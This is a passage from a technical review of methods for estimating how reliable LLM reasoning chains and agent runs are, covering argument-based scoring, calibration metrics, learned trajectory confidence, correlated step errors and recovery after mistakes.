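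However, users can fully inspect only the arithmetic. The model doesn't show how it arrived at a score of, say, 0.9, so an estimated base score is as unexplained as a direct answer. The guarantee also applies to mistaken corrections, so a user can push the system toward a wrong answer as reliably as toward a right one. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the system into a website where users can change a score with a slider, add arguments or upload documents. It limits the graphs to two layers to avoid overloading the user. Neither paper tests whether people's corrections make the answers more accurate overall.

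### Tests of the argument scores

The results depend on the confidence score the model assigns to each argument. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of obtaining these scores. One asks the model directly, and the other three generate ten samples and measure how much they agree in meaning. Semantic entropy groups samples with the same meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Eccentricity measures how far the samples lie from their common center, and LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) checks whether they support or contradict each other.

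The team tested three models and four versions of the system on the same three sets of claims, making 36 configurations in total. Asking directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of them and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ was best or tied for best in ten, and the other two methods were each best in one. Semantic entropy ran in only 24 configurations because it needs token probabilities, which the software could not get from GPT-4o mini's interface.

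Part of the difference may come from how Zhou and colleagues converted the sampling scores to the range from 0 to 1. They sorted the scores into 20 equally sized groups and spread the groups across the range, so most of a model's arguments could not receive high scores even if they were strong. They acknowledge that this probably hurt the sampling methods. Agreement may also be a poor measure of an argument's quality, because a model can produce several different good arguments for the same claim.

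The final strengths also worked poorly as probabilities in the experiment. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. When the argument scores came from direct questions, the system did worse than this in 11 of the 36 configurations, all with the two smaller models. The worst score was 0.353, for Gemma 2 on medical claims. GPT-4o mini always did better than 0.25, and its best score was 0.135. An overseer would need to check calibration separately for each model and type of claim.

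Probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested this with uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim came with a negation, a more specific version and a more general one. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The specific version should be less likely than the original, and the general version more likely.

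The test used 400 claims with six models and 100 with GPT-4o. The table gives averages over all seven models.

| Result | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Argumentative LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation miss a sum of 1 by more than 0.10 | 72.1% | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| Specific version scores lower | 58.4% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| General version scores higher | 71.8% | 72.9% | 72.6% |

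The argument system was about as inconsistent as the simpler methods, though it was at some disadvantage because it gave one answer per claim while the other two methods averaged five answers. With GPT-4o mini, it scored the specific version of a claim lower than the original in 69.2% of cases and the general version higher in 83.5%, compared with 62.7% and 77.1% for direct questions. Both tests counted equal scores as failures, and models tend to give round numbers, so some of the failures may be ties rather than reversals.

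The scores of a claim and its negation fail to add up to 1 because the model writes new arguments for the negated claim and scores them afresh, not because of DF-QuAD itself. In the Kepler example, if the two arguments switch sides for the negated claim and keep their scores, the negation gets 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425. This and the original 0.575 add up to exactly 1, and the same holds for any base score b if the negation starts at 1 − b. Reusing the same arguments would therefore remove the inconsistency, but the result could still be badly calibrated.

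### Arguments from several models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by collecting arguments from models that may know different things. Three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim, and optionally up to three more about each of those. *MArgE* merges the results into one tree, GPT-4o mini scores every argument, and DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength.

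With one layer of arguments and a neutral base score for the claim, the system reached 71.5% on TruthfulClaim, 69.5% on StrategyClaim and 58.0% on MedClaim. A majority vote among the three small models got 72.4%, 64.2% and 57.0%. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim, accuracy rose by about 13 points on average across the versions tested. With this rating and two layers of arguments, the system reached 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3%, compared with 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% for GPT-4o mini alone. The small models' arguments helped on the first set, made little difference on the second and hurt on the third, perhaps because the models have little medical knowledge.

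Ng and colleagues also compared the system with debates in which two small models argue opposite sides and GPT-4o mini picks the winner. When Llama and Phi debated on TruthfulClaim, accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%, depending on which model defended the correct answer and which went first. The argument system scored about 82% with the same two models and doesn't require assigning sides.

Combining models makes repeated evidence more likely, since several of them may offer the same argument. Under DF-QuAD, three copies of an argument with a strength of 0.6 have a combined strength of 0.94. One version of the system merges arguments with similar meanings to reduce this repetition, but its accuracy was 0.8 points lower on average than when the system kept them all. Accuracy depends only on whether the final strength is above or below 0.5, so repetition that raises a claim's strength from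 0.8 to 0.97 doesn't affect accuracy, but it would mislead an overseer who reads the strength as a degree of confidence.

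## Estimating the reliability of the whole chain directly

The methods so far combine step confidences or argument scores with a formula chosen in advance. The alternative is to estimate the chance that the outcome is right given the whole chain, either by asking a model or by learning from past chains.

Suppose 100 chains all have the four step confidences of the garden example. In half of them, the model also compares its price with a rough estimate, and 90% of these chains are right, compared with 50% of the others. An aggregation rule has to give all 100 chains the same number, and the best choice is 0.70, with a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster that also looks for the comparison can give 0.90 to the chains that include it and 0.50 to the rest, which lowers the Brier score to 0.17. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) states the general result that using more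 information about a chain can never make the best possible forecast worse. But a forecast learned from a few hundred chains may be far from the best possible one.

### Three kinds of end-to-end judgment

An outcome reward model is a classifier trained on a model's solutions to many problems, each labeled 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes the same loss as for a process reward model, but with one label per chain instead of one per step, so the score estimates the chance that the final answer is correct. If the correct answers are known, a program can label the solutions without anyone reading the steps. Scoring a finished chain takes one pass over the text. However, a chain that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out is also labeled 1, so the score doesn't estimate whether the reasoning is correct.

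A written verdict usually takes more computation. A language model receives the problem and the finished chain, writes out a check and then states whether the outcome is correct. In the garden example, it might redo the multiplication or estimate the pond's area again. An overseer can turn the verdict into a number by using the probability of the word "correct" at that point, or by repeating the check and taking the share of favorable verdicts. Prompting a model to do this requires no labels, but training it to give better verdicts, for example by rewarding those that match the known outcome, requires the same labels as an outcome reward model. A check can be as long as the chain, so eight checks may take several times as much computation as the original work.

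The method that needs the fewest resources is to ask the working model how likely its answer is to be right, which adds only a few tokens and requires no labels. But whatever caused the model to make a mistake during the task may also make its forecast wrong. Zhang, Xiong and Wu found that agents' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 on simple factual questions, 0.45 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and 0.66 on HLE. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, such forecasts did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

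*ChainUQ* (2026) uses one module to estimate the model's confidence in its conclusion directly and another to adjust this estimate according to how consistent the reasoning steps are. The method reads the model's internal states, so it doesn't work with closed models.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang, Xiong and Wu propose Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which keeps the step signals but learns how to combine them. It computes 48 features of the run, in four families, from the token probabilities of everything the agent writes. The table shows how well each family alone predicted success across 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks.

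| Family | Features | What they describe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Changes in confidence, such as the largest drop between steps | 0.794 |
| Position | 14 | Confidence in the first and last steps | 0.823 |
| Stability | 10 | Variation in confidence within steps | 0.828 |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps and tokens per step | 0.783 |
| All four | 48 | | 0.843 |

A logistic model turns the features x₁ to x₄₈ into a chain-level estimate:

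confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

Training fits the weights w and the constant b to past runs with known outcomes. In an invented example with two features, z is −1 + 3 × (last step's confidence) − 4 × (largest drop). In the garden example, the last confidence is 0.95 and the largest drop is 0.10, from step 2 to step 3, so z is 1.45 and the estimate is 0.81. In a trained model, the weight on the drop would come from the data instead of a fixed rule.

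With so many weights and so few runs, the model could easily fit noise, so training also penalizes large weights. One version keeps all 48 features, while the reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving about 5 features on average on one benchmark and 23 on another.

The main experiments used up to 500 tasks from each of eight benchmarks, with separate runs for training and testing. The table compares the reduced version with simpler scores on two of the benchmarks.

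| Method | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: Brier | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: Brier | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Last step's token probabilities | 0.424 | 0.413 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

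The drop in ECE on HLE, from 0.436 with temperature scaling to 0.031 with the fitted model, seems to show little more than that the fitted model learned how rarely this agent succeeds there. Temperature scaling, in its usual form, divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number. It can pull a confidence of 0.9 toward 0.5 but never below, so it can't produce good forecasts for an agent that usually fails. We can estimate the agent's success rate on HLE, p, from the table. When forecasts vary little, the Brier score is roughly p(1 − p) plus the square of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the temperature-scaled score, 0.278 − 0.436² is about 0.09, which implies a success rate of about 10%. A constant forecast of 0.10 would then have a Brier score of about 0.09, roughly the same as the fitted model's. On GPQA, the same calculation gives about 0.24 for a constant forecast,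 so the fitted model's 0.213 is a modest improvement.

The AUROC of 0.843 for the seven benchmarks together also needs careful interpretation. On single benchmarks, the reduced version scored between 0.64 and 0.82. Runs from a mixture of easy and hard benchmarks are easier to rank, because even a feature that only identifies a run's benchmark helps predict success.

The labels contain errors too. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the agents' answers with the reference answers, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts in 90–95% of checked cases. With such labels, an ECE of 0.031 can't show that the true calibration error is that small.

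The simple model did better than neural networks that took the raw sequence of token probabilities as input. The networks' results varied widely when they were trained on only 100 to 400 runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu also compared their method with an average over all the tokens in a run, but not with the product or the minimum of step confidences, so their results don't show how much a learned combination gains over those two rules.

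### Uncertainty that passes from step to step

A learned method can also weight the steps individually. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, calculate an agent's uncertainty over N steps as

U = √[(sum of (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)²) / N]

where Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, from its token probabilities, and Wᵢ is its weight. A step should get a high weight when the agent is off track. To estimate this, a small language model measures how far the work so far has strayed from the question and how poorly each observation fits the action that produced it. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a series of measurements, then converts these distances into weights. Its states are a correct path, a moderate deviation and a large deviation, and people have to label example steps to train it.

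The team tested three language models on three sets of questions. Averaged over the nine combinations, AUROC was 0.668 with equal weights, 0.726 with the raw distances as weights and 0.735 with the learned weights. Most of the gain came from measuring whether the agent was off track, and the hand-labeled steps added only about 0.01. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the learned weights scored 0.778, lower than a plain average (0.781) and weights that favored later steps (0.797). In all these versions, U can be used to rank runs, but it isn't a probability of failure.

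Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, use information theory instead of labels. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is zero when only one decision is possible and grows as the probabilities spread over more options. The entropy of the decision at step t has two parts:

H(decision t) = H(decision t given the earlier decisions) + I(decision t; earlier decisions)

The last term is the mutual information, which represents the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two databases with equal probability, and each database leads to a different fixed query. Once the agent has chosen, the query is certain, so measuring the query step alone gives zero uncertainty. Before the choice, though, both queries were equally likely, so the query step inherits one bit of uncertainty.

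To estimate these quantities, the method runs the agent ten times and samples ten decisions at every step. A ten-step task therefore takes about 1,000 sampled decisions. Calculating the inherited part exactly would take far more, so the method approximates it by measuring how much the sampled decisions at earlier steps differ in wording. This assumes that varied decisions at one step make later steps uncertain, but two differently worded searches may return the same page.

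The method then adds both parts over all the steps and adjusts for length. The sum counts inherited uncertainty more than once, although Duan and colleagues present it as the total uncertainty of the run. In the database example, the run contains one bit of uncertainty, from the choice of database, but the sum before the adjustment is two bits. The score may still rank runs well. On operating-system tasks, its average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the average was 0.628, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative. Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC on the operating-system tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the model.

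*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) introduced the running score that Gani and colleagues used as one of their three estimators. It first computes a confidence qᵢ for each step from the token probabilities and the step's relevance to the previous one. The running score is then

p₁ = q₁, and pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁ for later steps

With δ = 0.5 and the garden confidences as the q values, the scores are 0.95, 0.925, 0.86 and 0.91. The last score is above 0.80, the upper limit on the chance that all four steps are right. The formula also gives a step less weight as more steps follow it. A doubtful second step has a weight of 0.25 in the score one step later and less than 0.001 after ten more steps. This suits a model that corrects its mistakes, but not a chain in which everything depends on an early reading of the plan.

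A Bayesian network can represent such dependence as a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes leading to it. Suppose an agent that searches for evidence makes a good plan 80% of the time. It finds good evidence 90% of the time after a good plan and 30% of the time after a bad one. It then answers correctly 90% of the time with good evidence and 20% of the time without. Overall, it finds good evidence 78% of the time and answers correctly about 75% of the time. We can also use the network to infer the quality of the plan from the answer. If the answer is wrong, the chance that the plan was bad rises from 20% to about 46%.

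*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) applies this idea to an agent with a planner, an evaluator and a generator. The uncertainty signals come from differences in meaning and from the generator's assessment of its own output. The network worked better on HotpotQA, where uncertainty builds up over several searches, than on StrategyQA. On StrategyQA, the signals from the earlier stages were too unreliable for modeling the dependence between stages to help much.

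### Patterns within one chain and across several

Other methods look for a pattern in the chain instead of combining its scores. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tracks how uncertain the final answer is as the chain progresses. After each step, the method samples five completions and calculates the entropy of their answers, which is 0 if all five agree and 0.67 if they split three to two. A chain passes if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

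In a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems and the model Qwen2.5-7B, 68.8% of the chains that passed the test for steadily growing certainty had the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the others. Three repeat runs gave smaller gaps, of 5 to 14 percentage points. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%, but only 27% of the chains passed. The total fall in entropy didn't predict whether an answer was right, perhaps because a model can quickly become certain of a wrong one.

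Longer chains have more opportunities to fail the test, so it might mostly measure length. Zhao compared several ways of choosing which 221 of the 300 chains to keep. Keeping those that passed gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for the shortest chains and 62.4% for those the model rated best in a short check. But when Zhao averaged the error rate over all possible numbers of kept chains, length did as well as the entropy test. In an analysis that controlled for length and signs of difficulty, chains that passed still had more than twice the odds of a right answer, so the test seems to measure more than length.

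The number of tokens can also explain results that seem to depend on their probabilities. An existing method selects the tokens that matter most for the answer and multiplies their probabilities. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, replaced these probabilities with a single constant for each model and dataset, and calibration generally improved. The useful signal was apparently the number of selected tokens, since each additional token lowers the product.

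One method counts the tokens at which two models strongly disagree about what should come next. In its simplest form, the confidence starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each such token, reaching a minimum of 0.05 at ten or more. On four sets of mathematics problems, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.0%, compared with 42.4% when the average token probability was used as the confidence. Accuracy also fell almost steadily as the number of disagreements rose. Setting the threshold for strong disagreement requires a small validation set for each family of models.

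If several chains are available for the same question, the steps they share can also help estimate confidence in an answer. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) connect the chains into a graph by identifying steps with the same meaning. Suppose two of three chains answer £720 and one answers £680. A vote gives £720 a confidence of 0.67. If the two chains for £720 start differently but end with the same calculation, the graph merges that calculation into one node with a weight of 2. The score of a path is the product of its weights. The two paths to £720 score 2 each and the path to £680 scores 1, so the confidence in £720 is 4/5, or 0.80.

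On MATH500, this method had an AUROC of 81.5% with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 75.3% for voting. With a small Llama 3 model, the figures were 84.0% and 79.3%. The method assumes that an answer is more credible if many different routes lead to it, but it gives more weight to steps that the routes share. If both chains for £720 rely on the same misread scale, merging that step wrongly raises the confidence.

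Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GUT*, measure the complexity of such a graph instead. One version finds the stage with the most distinct steps and adds up their token-level uncertainties. Another follows the longest path, and a third passes uncertainty through the whole graph. The paper reports better results than 45 other methods across four models and five datasets. The score measures how much the model's reasoning varies on a question, so an overseer can't use it to decide which of two competing answers to accept.

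### Forecasts that change during a run

An overseer who follows a run as it happens needs a forecast that changes with each step. If Fₜ is the chance of success given everything seen up to step t, it should satisfy

Fₜ = average of Fₜ₊₁ over everything that might happen next

This coherence condition, known as the martingale property, follows from the rules of probability. Suppose the forecast for the garden problem is 0.65 and the model is about to check the pond. The check has a 0.75 probability of going well, which would raise the forecast to 0.75. Otherwise, the forecast will fall to 0.35. The probability-weighted average is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.65, so the current forecast is coherent. If the overseer expected the forecast to be 0.75 after the check whatever the result, it should be 0.75 already.

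A running product of step confidences fails this test as a forecast of the final outcome, because anyone who knows that risky steps remain can predict that the product will fall. It estimates only the chance that all the steps so far are right. In the garden example, a forecast of the whole chain would start at 0.65. If the overseer could tell whether each step was right as it happened, the forecast would rise to 0.68, 0.76, 0.95 and finally 1, or drop to 0 at the first error.

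Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who always gives 0.90 passes a coherence test even if every run fails. But if the forecasts are coherent and the last one equals the actual outcome, 0 or 1, all the earlier ones are calibrated. Testing coherence requires no labels, because it only compares forecasts with each other.

*Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a language model's earlier beliefs predict how those beliefs change during reasoning. Under the coherence condition they shouldn't, but in the tests they consistently did. Models tended to become more confident in what they already believed, so a belief of 0.7 might typically rise and one of 0.3 fall. Random measurement error can't easily explain this, because it has the opposite effect. An estimate that is too high by chance tends to be lower the next time.

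*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the condition to a model that answers the same question repeatedly and sees its own previous answers. These answers add no outside evidence, so the model's beliefs should not shift systematically. If the condition holds, the beliefs settle toward a limit, which can represent the model's final view. Both papers study beliefs about an answer. An agent's forecasts of its own success might behave differently, because the agent receives new information from its tools.

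### New settings and unlocated faults

The main weakness of a learned estimate is that it needs labeled chains from the setting where people will use it. Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted their model on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to HLE. It ranked the HLE chains about as well as a model fitted on HLE itself (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. Only about 10% of the chains succeeded, so the forecasts must have been far too high to use as probabilities.

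A change in the success rate can cause this even if everything else stays the same. Suppose half the training chains succeed, and a chain gets a score of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. If only 20% of chains succeed in the new setting, the odds should be a quarter as high, which gives a probability of 0.43. An overseer can make this correction with few labels by changing the constant b in the logistic model. Fifty labeled chains are enough to estimate a success rate of 10% with a standard error of about four percentage points.

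This doesn't help if the signs of failure also differ. A model fitted on simple factual questions was slightly better calibrated on HotpotQA than one fitted on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 compared with 0.082. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304 and its AUROC fell from 0.706 to 0.629, so it also ranked the chains less well.

Training on many settings is a partial solution. Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted a general model on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, whose tasks require planning and the use of several tools. The general model had a lower ECE than a model fitted on GAIA (0.118 vs. 0.142). But the GAIA model had a better Brier score (0.233 vs. 0.245) and a better AUROC (0.686 vs. 0.647), although there were only 165 GAIA tasks.

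A single estimate also doesn't show where a chain went wrong. The weights of a logistic model show which features lowered a score, but these are often symptoms rather than causes. For example, a bad search much earlier in the chain may cause high uncertainty in the last step. A written verdict can name the faulty step, but the check is itself a chain of reasoning and may name the wrong one. A Bayesian network can identify a likely stage, such as the planner, but not a particular mistake. An overseer who wants to repair a chain rather than discard it therefore still needs some assessment of the individual steps, even if a single number prompted the review.

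## Do steps fail together, and can a chain recover?

Multiplying the overall success rates of the steps gives the chance of an error-free chain only if errors at different steps are independent. That chance predicts the outcome well only if chains rarely recover from errors. Experiments contradict the first condition in many settings, and whether the second holds depends heavily on the task.

### Why steps depend on each other

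The simplest reason steps fail together is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy, with each step right 98% of the time, and half are hard, with each step right 82% of the time. Suppose also that steps within a task are independent. The average step is right 90% of the time, so multiplying over ten steps gives a 35% chance that a chain contains no error. The actual chance is 48%, the average of 82% for easy chains and 14% for hard ones. The product is too low because the errors cluster in the hard chains, many of which contain several.

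Errors also pass from one step to the next. If the model misreads the garden plan, every later figure that uses the reading is wrong too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, uses the term "cascade error" for a turn that is correct in itself but fails because earlier turns gave wrong results. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6, and cascade errors were the largest category among them. Such errors make steps dependent if each step is labeled by whether its figure is true, but not if it is labeled only by whether it follows from its input.

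The third cause is the shared context. A model reads what it has already written, so one mistake may make another more likely even if the later step doesn't use the wrong result. Lin and colleagues tested this with chains of four unrelated questions, which Qwen2.5-32B answered either in one context or in separate ones. They used mathematics and trivia questions, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. Errors were clearly correlated only for mathematics questions in a shared context, where the correlation was 0.089. All four answers were right in 42% of those chains, while the product of the average success rates was 37%. This evidence is weak because only one of the four results was positive, and only narrowly.

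All three causes make the product too low. The product is too high when success at one step makes a later failure more likely, for example when a thorough search uses up the time an agent needs to finish.

### The size of the gap

The correlation between two steps determines the gap between the product of their individual chances of being right and the true chance that both are right. Lin and colleagues extend this result to chains of any length. The following example has three steps, each right in 900 of 1,000 runs.

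| Step | Success rate in all runs (p) | Success rate in runs with no earlier error (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 (900 of 1,000) |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 (855 of 900) |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.961 (822 of 855) |

The product of the overall rates is 0.729, but 822 runs are free of errors, so the true reliability is 0.822. Replacing the overall rates with the conditional ones, one step at a time, shows where the gap of 0.093 comes from. Replacing the rate for step 2 raises the product from 0.729 to 0.7695, and replacing the rate for step 3 raises it to 0.822. In general, for a chain of n steps with reliability R,

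R − p₁p₂…pₙ = sum over k from 2 to n of (q₁…qₖ₋₁) × (qₖ − pₖ) × (pₖ₊₁…pₙ)

Each term is the effect of one replacement. The difference between the two rates at step k is

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all steps before step k are right, and ρₖ, which Lin and colleagues call the prefix coupling, is the correlation between getting step k right and getting all earlier steps right. The coupling is about 0.5 at both steps in the example, but the difference between the rates grows from 0.050 at step 2 to 0.061 at step 3 because fewer runs are free of errors by then. The last factor in the formula is 1/3 when 90% of runs are error-free, 1 when half are, and 3 when 10% are. Even weak coupling can therefore make the two rates very different late in a long chain.

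In each term of the result, the factors other than qₖ − pₖ are at most 1, so the gap can't exceed the sum of the differences |qₖ − pₖ|, which is 0.111 in the example.

The limit becomes useless for long chains. With 20 steps, a success rate of 90% per step and a coupling of about 0.13 throughout, it exceeds 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The limit is loose because it leaves out the factors that shrink each term. For example, the term for step 20 should include the chance that the first 19 steps are all right, which is only about 0.14. The formula for the gap stays exact at any length.

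The limit is mainly useful for estimating how far off the product could be if the coupling had some plausible value. It isn't a shortcut, because anyone with enough labeled chains to calculate it can also count how many of them are free of errors.

### Measurements on household tasks

Lin and colleagues measured the coupling in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to complete chores within 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a hand-coded planner that can plan how to finish a task from the current state. The length of the plan shows how far the agent is from the goal, so the team could label every step exactly. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes and Llama-3.1-8B played 416 over the same 134 games, so each model played a game three or four times on average. The team compared runs of the same game to separate the effect of earlier errors from differences in difficulty between games.

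The table shows the coupling within games under three definitions of a correct step, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| A step is correct if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't take the agent farther from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| is an action that the environment allows | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

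Qwen's coupling varies by a factor of eleven depending on the label. The first label is so lenient that about 96% of Llama's steps count as correct, which leaves few errors to correlate. Under this label, Qwen's coupling rises from 0.035 to 0.079 when the comparison is no longer limited to runs of the same game, so differences in difficulty between games seem to contribute about as much as earlier errors do.

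Even this weak coupling made the product clearly too low. Among Qwen's episodes that lasted at least 20 steps, the fraction with no wrong step up to that point was 0.622, while the product of the average success rates was 0.490. At 50 steps, the figures were 0.274 and 0.139. The gap is about 0.13 in both cases, but at 50 steps the true fraction is almost twice the product. The theoretical limit on the gap was 0.233 at 20 steps and 0.757 at 50.

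These figures are the chance of making no wrong step, not of completing the task. Successful episodes usually end early, so the figures for 50 steps come mainly from episodes that ran out of time. In about a quarter of those, the agent never stepped away from the goal but still failed, because it can also waste steps that bring it no closer. The experiment covers one simulated environment and two fairly small models, so the size of the coupling may be very different in other environments or models.

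### The assumption that errors are permanent

Predicting a chain's outcome with a rule that lets one bad step ruin the score, such as the product or minimum of local step confidences, assumes that the chain can't recover from an error. Conditional Reward Modeling, for example, makes this assumption true by definition, because it counts a chain as wrong only when it can no longer reach the right answer. But the scorer then has to judge whether recovery is still possible, which is much harder than checking a step.

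With local labels, the chance of success has two parts:

Pr(success) = R × s + (1 − R) × r

R is the chance that no step is wrong, s is the success rate of error-free chains, and r is the success rate of chains with an error. The product of the conditional step confidences correctly forecasts success if s is 1 and r is 0. In the four-step garden example, R is 0.65. If the model still gets the right price in a quarter of the chains with an error, the chance of success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.74.

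Recovery matters more in long chains. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of taking a sound chain off course, and each step after that has a 10% chance of bringing it back. After 100 steps, about 91% of chains are on course, compared with 37% if errors are permanent.

In ALFWorld, agents often undid an error but rarely completed the task afterwards. Among episodes with an error, the planner's remaining plan returned to its pre-error length in 60% of Qwen's and 63% of Llama's, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded. The totals imply that error-free episodes succeeded about 78% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Qwen's overall success rate was 51%, and episodes that succeeded after an error contributed only about four of those percentage points.

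Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the step limit, because agents used up their remaining steps undoing their errors. When the first error came early, only 3% of Qwen's episodes and 6% of Llama's succeeded. Difficulty probably contributes too. The hardest type of task took Qwen 46 steps on average, so those episodes had more opportunities for error and few steps to spare even without one. A larger step limit might raise the recovery rate considerably. For these agents and this limit, though, predicting failure after the first error is wrong in at most one in ten of the episodes with an error.

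### Self-correction in written reasoning

A model that reasons in text can recover from a wrong step without deleting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into chains of thought. On GSM8K problems, models from the R1 family left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error and recovered much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of cases from the harder MATH500.

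A low score for a chain with an uncorrected error is appropriate if the overseer wants sound reasoning. But as a prediction of whether the final answer is correct, that score would be wrong for most of the R1 chains. However, an inserted error may be easier to overcome than one of the model's own, since the model might never have made it.

Recovery was less common in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which studied chains with at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models, but they still reached the right answer in only 23% of such chains on a set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often, in 24.5% of such chains. In chains with no detected failure, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time, so avoiding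 errors matters far more on these tasks than recovering from them.

Among chains with a detected failure, those that included self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in the right answer. Models may correct themselves more often on problems they find easier, so self-correction may not account for the whole difference.

Some apparent corrections don't remove the error. *FoE* (2026) traces how reasoning models reuse a wrong value or assumption, which then produces further errors. It found that later corrections often changed the wording but kept the error, and that continuing to reason after the first solution could make the result worse. A scorer that treats every announced correction as a recovery would therefore overestimate how often chains recover.

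To correct an error, a model has to notice it and know how to fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open models without extended reasoning and concluded that the main difficulty is noticing errors while reasoning. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they knew where the error was, so fixing errors was also a serious difficulty.

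*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the remaining ones lie deeper in the reasoning, where self-correction rarely reaches them. If so, stronger models could make fewer errors overall but be less likely to recover from the ones they make.

### Recovery after an action

Recovery is harder for agents because their errors can change the world outside the text. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 agent errors from customer service, tool use and simulated apps. They restored the situation just after each error and let other models continue. A complete recovery required correcting the error, doing no further damage and finishing the task. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

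The best of twelve models completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a repair plan. These rates include 15 errors that Dokme and colleagues proved were impossible to fix. The team demonstrated a fix for 57 others and could not determine whether the rest could be fixed. Among the 18 customer service errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 recoveries when it had a plan. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the errors but did not complete any recoveries.

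Correcting an error and completing the task can therefore each happen without the other. In the simulated apps, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. Some of these passed the test for task success even though the agent had made a payment twice. For such a run, an accurate forecast of task success could still mislead an overseer who cares about the extra payment.

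Corrections also didn't always last. In the tool-use tasks, open models with a repair plan corrected the error in 57 runs but later undid the correction in ten of them. A survival label can also change abruptly. In the cases where the team could establish exactly when an error became impossible to fix, this happened at the wrong action itself.

### Errors that cause more errors

Recovery is also difficult because a model's earlier mistakes can make it less accurate on later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task with many turns. At each turn, the model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. They scored only whether the model updated the total correctly, so an earlier error didn't count against it again.

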